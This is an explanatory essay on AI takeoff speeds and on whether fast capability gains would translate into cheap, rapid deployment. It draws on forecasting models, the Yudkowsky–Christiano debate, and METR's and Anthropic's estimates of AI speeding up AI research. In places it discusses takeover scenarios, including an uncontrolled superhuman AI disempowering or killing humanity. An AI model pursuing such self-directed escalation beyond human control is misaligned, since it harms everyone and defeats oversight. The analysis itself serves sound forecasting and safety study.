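# Would a fast AI takeoff bring cheap and rapid deployment?

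## What is a fast takeoff, and what would it mean for its gains to be deployable?

A fast takeoff is a rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) by orders of magnitude (repeated factors of ten) over months or a few years. People who expect one usually think it would come from AI systems that do AI research themselves, with each generation helping to build a better one. People who predict cheap access to AI, bold pricing by the companies that sell it or sudden economic change often assume a fast takeoff. They also assume, with much less discussion, that the gains would reach users almost as soon as they existed. But a company might have an AI system that can do an accountant's work before anyone outside the company can use it.

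### Definitions and their units

Capability has no natural unit, so describing its growth in orders of magnitude requires choosing a measure. One common measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. A model whose time horizon grows from one hour to a hundred hours has gained two orders of magnitude. Most definitions of takeoff instead use the time between two milestones, and they differ mainly in which milestones they use.

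In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, a level vastly beyond human ability. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, gives his categories: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The shorter times seem less strange given what Bostrom called crossover, the point beyond which a system's own work, rather than that of its human builders, drives most of its further improvement. On this scale, though, most of what people now call a fast takeoff would count as moderate. Researchers still study this interval in its own right. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), describes its starting point, human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI), as a next-decade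 target for many of the largest AI organisations.

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test of takeoff speed based on world economic output rather than intelligence. A takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. It is fast if the one-year doubling comes without that earlier four-year doubling. Even a slow takeoff would involve growth of about 19% a year during the four-year doubling, compared with a recent rate of about 3%. Tom Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report* calculated how long each past doubling of world output took. Between 1100 and 1913, each doubling took between a third and a half as long as the one before, and the speed-ups since 1913 have been smaller still. Skipping the four-year doubling would break that pattern, with a possible precedent around the agricultural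 revolution.

Davidson's preferred measure covers an earlier period than Bostrom's. It runs from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned doing it in 2020. Cognitive tasks include the thinking involved in physical jobs, such as a plumber's diagnosis of a leak, but not the manual work. The 20% threshold is admittedly arbitrary. In a summary published by the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson explains that a few one-off successes such as automated driving might account for 5%, and that by 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. His median forecast for this period is about three years. He chose this measure over Bostrom's because he thinks the larger disagreement is about how long the world will have AI that is hugely useful but still below human level.

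A hypothetical trajectory shows how far these definitions can diverge. As in a reply to the blog post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, AI output adds to human output and triples every year. Human output grows by 3% a year and reaches 100 at the start of 2034, when AI output equals it. AI output is therefore about 1 at the start of 2030, 11 at the start of 2032 and 300 at the start of 2035. World output rises from 90 in 2030 to 200 in 2034 and 403 a year later. I also assume that AI passes Davidson's 20% mark at the start of 2032, which fits his estimate that such AI could add about a tenth to world output. It then reaches human level across the board at the start of 2034, and superintelligence follows within the year.

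In a variant of this scenario, the same systems appear on the same dates, but the companies that build them keep them in-house until the start of 2034, then release them all to customers who are ready to use them. World output grows 3% a year until 2034 and quadruples over the next twelve months.

| Definition | AI goes into use at once | Companies hold AI back until 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: human level to superintelligence | Under a year: moderate | Under a year: moderate |
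| Davidson: 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Two years | Two years |
| Christiano: four-year doubling before a one-year doubling | Slow | Fast |

On Christiano's test, slower deployment has turned a slow takeoff into a fast one, even though the systems' capabilities are the same. If customers instead needed forty years to absorb the technology, output might never double in a single year. This arithmetic is simpler than any real economy. The same reply points out that humans and AI will partly complement each other, and that the stock of buildings, machines and chips grows more slowly than software improves, both of which would lengthen the process. The post itself describes the opposite worry, that AI might have little effect on world output until shortly before it dominates it, even if the technology improves smoothly.

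In much of the argument about takeoff, people have used the same words to mean different things. The blog post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* complains that "slow" came to mean "smooth", although a smooth takeoff may well produce superhuman AI sooner, because useful early systems help build later ones. One commenter on the post notes that "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another, and sensibly recommends specifying a start, an end and a length of time. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander illustrates the same confusion with the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous at every point but still dangerous to ski down.

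### Capability and impact

Christiano's test gave a different answer in the table because it concerns AI's effects on the world, whereas Bostrom's and Davidson's measures concern what AI systems can do. In the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Davidson draws this distinction between capability takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human level, and impact takeoff speed, which is how quickly its effect on the world grows over the same period.

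A fast capability takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* describes how the two could differ in speed. Regulation, safety concerns and other bottlenecks might keep advanced AI out of the economy and ease only over decades, so that impact lags far behind capability. Or delays to adoption might shrink as systems improve, so that impact takes off faster than capability did. Physical inputs also matter, since no amount of thinking can replace the timber and concrete in a house. In the growth model Davidson uses, unlimited cognitive labour would raise world output only about fourfold if technology and the stock of physical capital stayed fixed.

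Davidson thinks impact is probably the more important of the two, but he trusts his forecasts of it less because they need extra assumptions about equipment, regulation and the tedious work of fitting AI into existing organisations. His model leaves out the lags between developing AI and deploying it. Other takeoff arguments make a similar choice, sometimes openly. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* sets aside whether or when AI workers will be ready to deploy, and explores what would follow if capabilities kept advancing. It is reasonable to set a hard question aside, but a forecast that leaves out deployment is not evidence that deployment would be quick. Readers treat it as such evidence when they take a three-year takeoff to mean a three-year economic transformation.

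RAND, an American policy research organisation, has a finer division. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, distinguish three stages:

- Capability existence: a system with the ability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that developed it.
- Operational deployment: widely used products or workflows incorporate the ability, before any broad effect on society.
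- Societal transformation onset: the ability begins to affect productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics measurably and on a significant scale.

Sarma and colleagues observe that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because they are forecasting different stages. Sarma and colleagues also describe a scenario in which capabilities improve fast but diffusion, the spread of an available technology into actual use, is slow. Progress would then be rapid inside laboratories, but outsiders would see little of it until the companies decided to deploy.

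Davidson's word "readily" offers a workable standard for whether a gain in capability is deployable. AI can readily perform a task if organisations would profit from doing the necessary engineering and rearranging of work, and could finish within a year by making it one of their priorities. Readily automating the task also requires enough computing power to run as many copies as it takes to replace everyone who does it. An AI that could perform half of all cognitive tasks would automate almost nothing if the world had only enough chips to run one copy. The standard is still generous, because it covers what organisations could do if they tried, and most organisations have other priorities.

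### Computing, tokens and prices

AI companies use computing power, or compute, for two main purposes. They use training compute to build a model, feeding it vast amounts of text and practice problems and adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. They use inference compute to run the finished model each time somebody gives it work. A company pays for a training run once, no matter how many customers use the model, but its inference bill grows with every use.

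Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Providers generally set a token price in dollars per million tokens, and charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. The cost of a job depends on both the token price and the number of tokens used. Suppose one model costs $10 per million tokens and writes 200,000 tokens to finish a task, so the task costs $2. If another model costs $4 per million tokens but needs a million tokens for the same task, the task costs $4, twice as much.

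When people say AI is getting cheaper, they may mean either of two prices. The constant-capability price is the lowest price for a fixed level of performance from any model. The frontier price is the price of the best model on sale at a given time. The constant-capability price can fall sharply while the frontier price stays the same, and customers whose work needs the best model will then benefit little.

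The two prices reflect a distinction between capability, meaning which tasks an AI can do at all, and efficiency, meaning how much work it does per unit of computing. Serving the same model from half as many chips raises efficiency without adding any new ability. A model that solves a problem no earlier model could, but needs a month on a thousand chips to do it, is a gain in capability that may be very poor value. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of AI that speeds up AI research, treats the two as separate conditions for a self-sustaining acceleration. Better software must get more work out of existing chips and also reduce the share of research tasks that only humans can do, and the weaker of these two effects sets the limit. So even within AI research, progress on one does not guarantee progress on the other, and there is still less reason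 to expect every large gain in capability to come with a low running cost.

Davidson started from a more optimistic assumption. He thought $10 an hour would already rent enough chips to match a standard estimate of the human brain's processing, so AI able to do a task would soon do it more cheaply than a person. But he cautioned that demand for chips could push their price back up once AI was adding trillions of dollars to the economy, and that the first AI able to do a valuable task might be very expensive to run, with the price falling only later. Chip supply might be less of a problem if human-level AI takes an immense amount of computing to train, because a world with enough chips to train it would be close to having enough to run a billion copies. This argument gets weaker the easier such AI is to train, and easy training is also one of the things that would make a takeoff fast.

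### From capability to revenue

The belief that a fast takeoff would bring cheap and rapid deployment, and would pay for itself, is an inference with five links:

1. AI capability jumps by orders of magnitude within months or a few years.
2. A given level of capability quickly becomes cheap to use.
3. Providers release what they have built.
4. Organisations take it up and change how they work.
5. Revenue arrives in time to pay for the computing.

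Any of these can fail while the others hold. Capability might keep rising at a brisk but ordinary pace, limited by a shortage of chips, data or time for experiments. It might jump but stay expensive to use, if the new abilities need very long runs or if customers bid up the price of scarce chips. A provider with a cheap, capable system might withhold it because it is dangerous, because the law is unclear, or because it earns more by speeding up the provider's own research than by serving customers. And a hospital that can buy such a system may still need years to settle who is liable for its mistakes. Uneven adoption of the AI already on sale makes this a real concern.

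Someone can be fairly confident of each link and still have reason to doubt the conclusion, because it depends on all five. If each link had an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all five holding would be about one in three. These figures are only illustrative, and some links are less certain than others.

Timing matters most for revenue. A provider that cuts its price tenfold needs customers to buy more than ten times as much before its income rises, and its data centre commitments fall due whether or not sales have grown that much. Revenue and the investment it attracts also fund the next round of training, so late revenue could slow the rise in capability itself.

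## How could capability rise by orders of magnitude within months?

If AI did AI research, capability could rise by orders of magnitude within months, because each improvement would help find the next. Whether progress would keep accelerating or slow down depends largely on how quickly good ideas get harder to find.

### The feedback loop

AI improves when developers use more computing power or better software. Software here means everything except hardware, including algorithms, training data and the programs that let a model use tools. More chips require factories, which take years to build, but better software can run on existing chips. The fastest scenarios therefore involve a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress on a fixed stock of chips.

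*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) describes how such a rise might begin. Training a leading model takes far more computing than running one copy, so once a company has trained the model, it can use the same chips to run hundreds of thousands of copies, and within a few years probably millions. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Davidson guesses that fewer than a hundred top researchers may be behind the biggest innovations today, so the research workforce could suddenly grow enormously. But the first automated researchers might be much less productive than this suggests. If each one needs thousands of seconds of computation to match a second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect the computation needed to fall quickly.

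After that, the loop has three steps:

1. AI systems do research and find an improvement in software.
2. The improvement lets the same chips do more research each month, because they can run more copies or more capable ones.
3. The enlarged workforce looks for the next improvement, which is harder to find because the easiest ones came first.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model that measures progress in research papers. At first the chips can run one AI, which writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, two AIs need three months to write them. If the one after that takes eighteen, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress slows down. But if each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second doubling takes a month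 and a half, and every later one takes three quarters as long as the one before. Taken literally, the model implies that efficiency would become infinite after eight months. Progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last.

### How long each doubling takes

The returns to software research, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the relevant research anyone has ever done. If r is 2, doubling cumulative effort doubles efficiency twice, making it four times as high.

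Suppose the number of chips is fixed, AI does all the research, and nothing is lost by having many researchers work in parallel. Then r determines how the time per doubling changes:

1. One doubling of efficiency requires 1/r doublings of cumulative effort, so cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Because cumulative effort grows by the same factor every time, the new effort needed for each doubling is also 2^(1/r) times the new effort needed for the one before. At r = 1, for example, cumulative effort goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, so successive doublings need 1, 2 and 4 units of new effort.
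3. Software is now twice as efficient as it was during the previous doubling, so the same chips do research twice as fast. Dividing the effort by this speed gives 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r - 1).

Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r - 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows the results when the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000 times) |
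|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 8 days | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2 months | 38 months |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 29 months | 148 months |

Six months is a cautious starting point, since Eth and Davidson estimated that efficiency was already doubling about that often in early 2025, when people did most of the research. They guess that full automation might shorten a doubling to a month or two. If the first doubling takes one month, every total in the table is one sixth as long, and ten doublings take about 25 months even at r = 0.8. That is less time than ten doublings would take with accelerating progress (r = 1.2) and a six-month start. So over the first few orders of magnitude, the initial speed can matter more than whether progress accelerates.

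A thousand researchers working in parallel will duplicate some of each other's work and have to share chips for experiments, so it is unrealistic to assume that nothing is lost in parallel work. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, allow for both problems with a parameter p, which is how many times the pace of progress doubles when parallel research labour doubles. Each doubling then takes 2^(p(1/r - 1)) times as long as the last. Their median value for p is 0.3, which changes the totals for r = 2, 1.2 and 0.8 to about 39, 52 and 77 months. This brings both explosions and fizzles closer to the 60 months that steady progress would take.

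It is harder to drop the assumption that AI can do every part of the research, because any tasks that still need people may hold up the rest.

### Estimates of the speed and size of the rise

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), an influential early attempt to quantify this, measured progress in effective compute, which is the amount of computing in the largest training run multiplied by the quality of its software. Effective compute can grow because software improves, chips get cheaper, or a company spends more on training. Davidson estimated how much more effective compute it would take to train AI that could readily perform all cognitive tasks than AI that could readily perform 20% of them. His best guess was four orders of magnitude, although he found anything from one to eight plausible.

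The size of this gap is mostly a matter of judgement. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson points out that human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains. If chimpanzees could not do 20% of human tasks, a model three times larger might close most of the gap, and training it would take roughly ten times as much computing. But the gap could be larger if AI is unusually good at some tasks and poor at others. People have automated most of the cognitive tasks of 1700 with methods that came nowhere near automating the rest, and AI could similarly automate a fifth of today's tasks while remaining far from automating the others.

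Davidson then estimated how long it would take to cross the gap. With human investment alone, effective compute would grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, so four orders would take eight years. A fuller model with more bottlenecks raised this to twelve years, and adding AI's own contribution to research cut it to five. His median forecast of about three years came from running many simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. It is shorter partly because the typical simulated gap was smaller than four orders of magnitude. A tenth of the simulations took less than ten months, and another tenth took more than twelve years.

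Davidson made this forecast in 2023, when he thought software was doubling about once a year, half the pace he and Eth estimated two years later. In his forecast, a takeoff can be fast without any sudden breakthrough. He gave about a 15% chance that takeoff would last less than a year and progress would stay continuous throughout. In the fastest cases, companies suddenly devote a much larger share of the world's chips to a single training run. That is easiest if human-level AI needs little computing to train, because the largest runs would then still be using only a small share of the chips. Cutting his assumed training requirement by a factor of 100,000 raised his overall chance of a takeoff within a year from about 25% to about 40%.

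Eth and Davidson asked whether software progress could keep accelerating without more chips or spending. They estimated r at roughly 1 to 4 by comparing how fast algorithms had improved with how fast the research workforce had grown. But researchers made those improvements while their supply of chips was growing, which let them run more and larger experiments. For a fixed supply, Eth and Davidson lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2. They did not lower it further because better software reduces the computing each experiment needs, and because researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. OpenAI, for instance, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing.

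If the first doubling takes six months, the simple rule gives 20 months for a thousandfold improvement at r = 2 and more than 500 years at r = 0.5. Davidson and Houlden's allowance for parallel work still leaves a range of about three to fifteen years. Eth and Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that AI has fully automated AI research, chips are fixed and society does not intervene. They were reluctant to give a number, which seems reasonable because so much depends on r, which nobody has measured under these conditions.

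Software could improve dramatically even if progress later slowed down. If r were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, software would improve about thirtyfold in the first year before the slowdown.

Davidson and Houlden asked how large the explosion might be. They start with AI that can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much research labour, but the supply of chips for experiments stays the same, so they expect software progress to speed up only between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. They also assume that software can improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before it reaches its limits, and that r falls towards zero as it does so. The range of 6 to 16 is perhaps their shakiest input, because it depends on guesses about how much less efficiently AI learns than a person does, and then on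 how far human learning falls short of the best possible.

One estimate gives about a 60% chance of more than three years' worth of AI progress, at recent rates, within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so three years' worth of progress would mean a thousandfold increase. The estimate applies only after AI has fully automated AI research, and only if nobody pauses to understand the results, check that they are safe or assess the legal risk. The supply of chips would probably also keep growing, which would add to the progress.

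Most of this forecast would hold without runaway acceleration. Davidson and Houlden assume software has been doubling every three months, twice as often as in the earlier estimate, because they also count gains in capability. A median speed-up of eight times would shorten each doubling to about eleven days. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so matching three years of overall progress through software alone would take six years' worth of software progress, or 24 doublings. At eleven days each, these would take about nine months, even if progress never got any faster.

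Progress is about as likely as not to accelerate. Davidson and Houlden began with an estimate of r = 1.4 from image-recognition software. They doubled it because more efficient training also produces more capable models, then raised it to about 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. They then lowered it to 3 because there would be no extra chips for experiments, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick the easy ideas that come with each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns tend to worsen over time. Each adjustment is sensible, but each is larger than the 0.2 gap between the final estimate and r = 1, the threshold for acceleration.

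### The time it takes to train a model

One objection is that developers usually have to train a new model from scratch to benefit from better algorithms, and training the most powerful systems takes months. Even if a million researchers could invent the next design in a day, they could still have to wait months to use it.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates that progress would still accelerate despite retraining, but that the acceleration would take about 20% longer. A company can use an efficiency gain to train a better model in the same time, or an equally good model in less time. In the note's central case, software must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles (the simple rule gives six at r = 1.2). If the company uses one more doubling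 to halve the length of its training runs, the whole cycle takes half as long after six doublings instead of five.

That result depends on training runs having already become shorter as AI took over more of the research. If full automation arrives while a run still takes 100 days, the delay is much larger. In one of the note's spreadsheet examples, an explosion that would take five months without retraining takes sixteen months with it. Across the note's cases, retraining makes the process about three times as long if runs initially take 100 days, and about twice as long if they initially take 30. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months if training runs still take three months when it begins. The reply also depends on being able to spread training over more chips at once, and Forethought acknowledges that retraining could be a much bigger obstacle if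 that is impossible.

Retraining therefore seems likely to slow the rise in capability rather than prevent it, though the delay matters a good deal if the whole rise is expected within months. Developers could avoid some of the delay by improving a model without retraining it from scratch, such as by giving it better tools or instructions, or training it further on a narrower set of tasks. Nobody knows how much these methods could raise capability by themselves. When Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their simulations, with training runs that shorten as progress accelerates, their main probabilities changed by only a percentage point or two.

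Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes training time part of a more general argument. Whenever r is above 1, the simple rule implies that doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. With r = 2 and a first doubling of six months, that time is about 20.5 months. The twentieth doubling would take six hours, and the thirtieth about eleven minutes. Economists' models of the feedback loop often behave like this because they treat improvement as continuous, as if every gain went straight back into research.

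Real improvement comes in steps. Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time, and proves that capability can approach infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough that infinitely many steps take a finite total time. This cannot happen if the generation time has any minimum, however short, no matter how much each generation improves on the last. Growth can still be faster than exponential. Ord thinks a likely course is that growth speeds up as AI takes over the research, settles into a very fast exponential once generations cannot get any shorter, and then levels off as AI approaches some limit.

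None of this rules out a rise by orders of magnitude. Three generations of three months each, every one ten times better than the last, would produce a thousandfold gain in nine months even if the generations didn't get shorter. Ord stresses that just running research ten times faster would fit a decade of progress into a year, with many of the same dangers. His result does make an explosion harder to recognise from early data, because a few months of rising growth rates could lead to very different outcomes. The choice of measure also matters, because a model's time horizon could in principle become infinite if the model became perfectly reliable at the kind of tasks in the test, even while it lacked other abilities that people have.

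### Use and revenue before a takeoff

The models so far assume that capability rises fairly smoothly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of superhuman AI since the early 2000s, thinks they leave out the most important possibility, that AI crosses a threshold. He and Paul Christiano debated this at length in 2021.

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Their brains are very similar, but chimpanzees have less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. Evolution modestly changed an existing design, and the result could learn almost anything, including many things it had never evolved to do. He thinks an AI project could discover a similar change. Its earlier prototypes might contain nearly all the same technology and still be of little use, much as a nuclear pile just short of a self-sustaining reaction produces very little power.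 One project could then cross the threshold with a system unlike anything on sale.

Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers are trying hard to make their systems useful. If an ability is valuable, they will look for crude versions of it early and improve them step by step. AI that could transform itself in a month would appear before AI that could do it in a day, probably years before, so the slower system would start the takeoff. Because companies would by then be investing enormous sums, a single project would struggle to get far ahead of its rivals. Christiano does expect progress to become extremely fast, with AI perhaps doubling the pace of research in a year, then again in six months, then in three, but he expects the world to notice before that happens.

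Part of this disagreement is about generation time. In a nuclear chain reaction, a generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second, so going slightly past the threshold has huge effects almost immediately. If AI has to spend months training each successor, crossing r = 1 is much less abrupt. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes about five months at r = 1.2 and about seven at r = 0.8, a difference that would be hard to detect at the time. Yudkowsky's scenario is more plausible if an AI can improve itself directly, or if a single discovery can produce as much progress as many ordinary doublings.

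The two views also lead to very different expectations about business. Christiano expects AI to be useful across many industries before the fastest phase, with revenue probably in the trillions of dollars a year and investment to match. On his view, customers would already have used slightly worse systems for years, and weak sales would be some evidence that a takeoff was not close. The one exception he allows is that progress could jump if people refused for a long time to let capable AI do AI research and then changed their minds.

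Yudkowsky does not expect revenue to give much warning. He thinks regulation and institutional inertia would keep AI out of much of the economy, so a company might build a system able to end the world before regulators approved a self-driving car made with the same technology. He thinks AI could earn a great deal in lightly regulated businesses such as programming or artificial companions, but his argument does not depend on this. He adds that even a very useful product might earn its maker little if several companies compete to sell it. After the threshold, he expects a superhuman AI that nobody controls to kill everyone, so AI would not earn revenue then either.

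Someone who expects a sudden leap in capability followed by a boom in cheap AI services is therefore combining Yudkowsky's prediction about the leap with Christiano's prediction about the economy. The combination is possible, but neither man's reasoning supports it, so it needs its own argument.

Davidson's position is closer to Christiano's. In his companion post on the compute-centric framework, he gives about a 15% chance that AI will be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy when it first becomes able to disempower humanity. This could happen if capability rises too fast for businesses to keep up, or if developers would rather use their best systems to build better ones. He puts the chance this low because $3 trillion corresponds to automating only about 6% of cognitive tasks, and he expects AI to be able to do well over half of them by then.

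## Does the evidence point to such a rise?

By one measure, AI capability is already rising about tenfold a year. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizons on software and research tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that these horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had time horizons of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

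If a fast takeoff means only a rise by orders of magnitude over a few years, one has begun by this measure. But companies have achieved this rise partly by training each generation of models with far more computing power, so the trend does not show that AI is driving its own improvement. For years of progress to fit into months, AI research would have to keep accelerating on roughly the chips that already exist, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

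### What time horizons measure

Any single estimate of a model's time horizon is very uncertain. Understanding AI points out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks remained that could show its upper limit. The trend is more reliable than any single estimate. Time horizons used to double about every seven months, and they now double faster.

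A bigger problem is the choice of tasks. Most have a clear scope, need little outside context and have answers that a computer can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests that depend more on judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. It also asked models to score philosophical arguments, which they did less well than people.

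This pattern fits the way developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that succeed, which works best when a computer can check success quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that other abilities may not have sped up as much. AI research requires some work that is easy to check, such as making a training program run faster, and some that is much harder to check, such as deciding whether an idea is worth testing for a month on a company's chips.

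### Lines of code and the pace of research

In June 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published unusually detailed figures on its own use of AI. According to *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

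Anthropic accepts that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. In March 2026 the company polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller. METR (2026) is more sceptical of this kind of evidence. It objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions in an earlier Anthropic staff survey, and noted that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

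Writing code is also only part of the job. Suppose it takes up 40 of the 100 hours in a research project, and AI makes it eight times as fast. The whole project then takes 65 hours, so it goes about 1.5 times as fast. If AI wrote the code instantly, the project would still take 60 hours. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it. Its staff cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it, and they have more new ideas than they can pursue.

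Claude is getting better at the other 60 hours too, though the evidence is easy to misread. Anthropic regularly gives its models a small training program and asks them to make it run faster. In May 2025 the models made it about three times as fast on average, and by April 2026 about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original program was, so the comparison with a person is more informative than the 52-fold figure. In both cases, somebody else had already set the goal.

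Anthropic tested research judgement by collecting 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best of April 2026. On 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is evidence of progress, but the 64% does not show that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff, because Anthropic picked those moments knowing that the researcher could have done better.

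In a more ambitious experiment, teams of Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work and used about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

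METR researcher Kwa (2026) tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for a researcher's total output. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every economic model he considered implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled that output. Others at METR disagree with him. The assumption about quality is doubtful, since many at Anthropic thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and only roughly as good by mid-2026.

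Doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily double the pace of AI progress either, because progress also depends on chips. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated that AI sped up the company's overall progress by only 15 to 20%. A month later, his researchers' median estimate was that AI increased their individual output fourfold. The two estimates are compatible because individual output is only one of the things that determine overall progress.

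Later estimates are much higher. By September, Anthropic was putting the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The most detailed outside estimate is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

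Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main supporting figures. Scores on an index of many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast, a much larger effect than Amodei had estimated nine months earlier. The two estimates measure slightly different things, but it is hard to explain such a large difference by definitions alone.

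There are good reasons for caution. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. This might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders must trust METR's judgement to an uncomfortable degree.

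Some observers think the finding shows that Anthropic has already met the threshold for dramatic acceleration in its own safety policy. The threshold is met when overall progress is twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly responsible. Anthropic told prospective investors that it might "imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it already has. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

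Even a confirmed doubling would not show whether progress can sustain its own acceleration. Anthropic's supply of chips grew throughout the period, so nobody has yet observed what AI researchers can do with a fixed supply.

### Why capability and efficiency both have to improve

Earlier models of the feedback loop assume that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, a research organisation, finds this implausible in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Taken literally, it means that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks, some of which only people can do.

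In his model, a company has a fixed number of researchers and a fixed stock of chips. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work the chips do on those tasks. Efficiency rises if AI does a task better or uses less compute to do it. The tasks are complements, so extra work on one only partly makes up for a shortage on another.

The table applies his formula to a range of cases. A value of 10 means that people and AI together do ten times as much research as the people could do alone.

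| Work the chips can do, compared with the human staff | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 | 207 | 959 |

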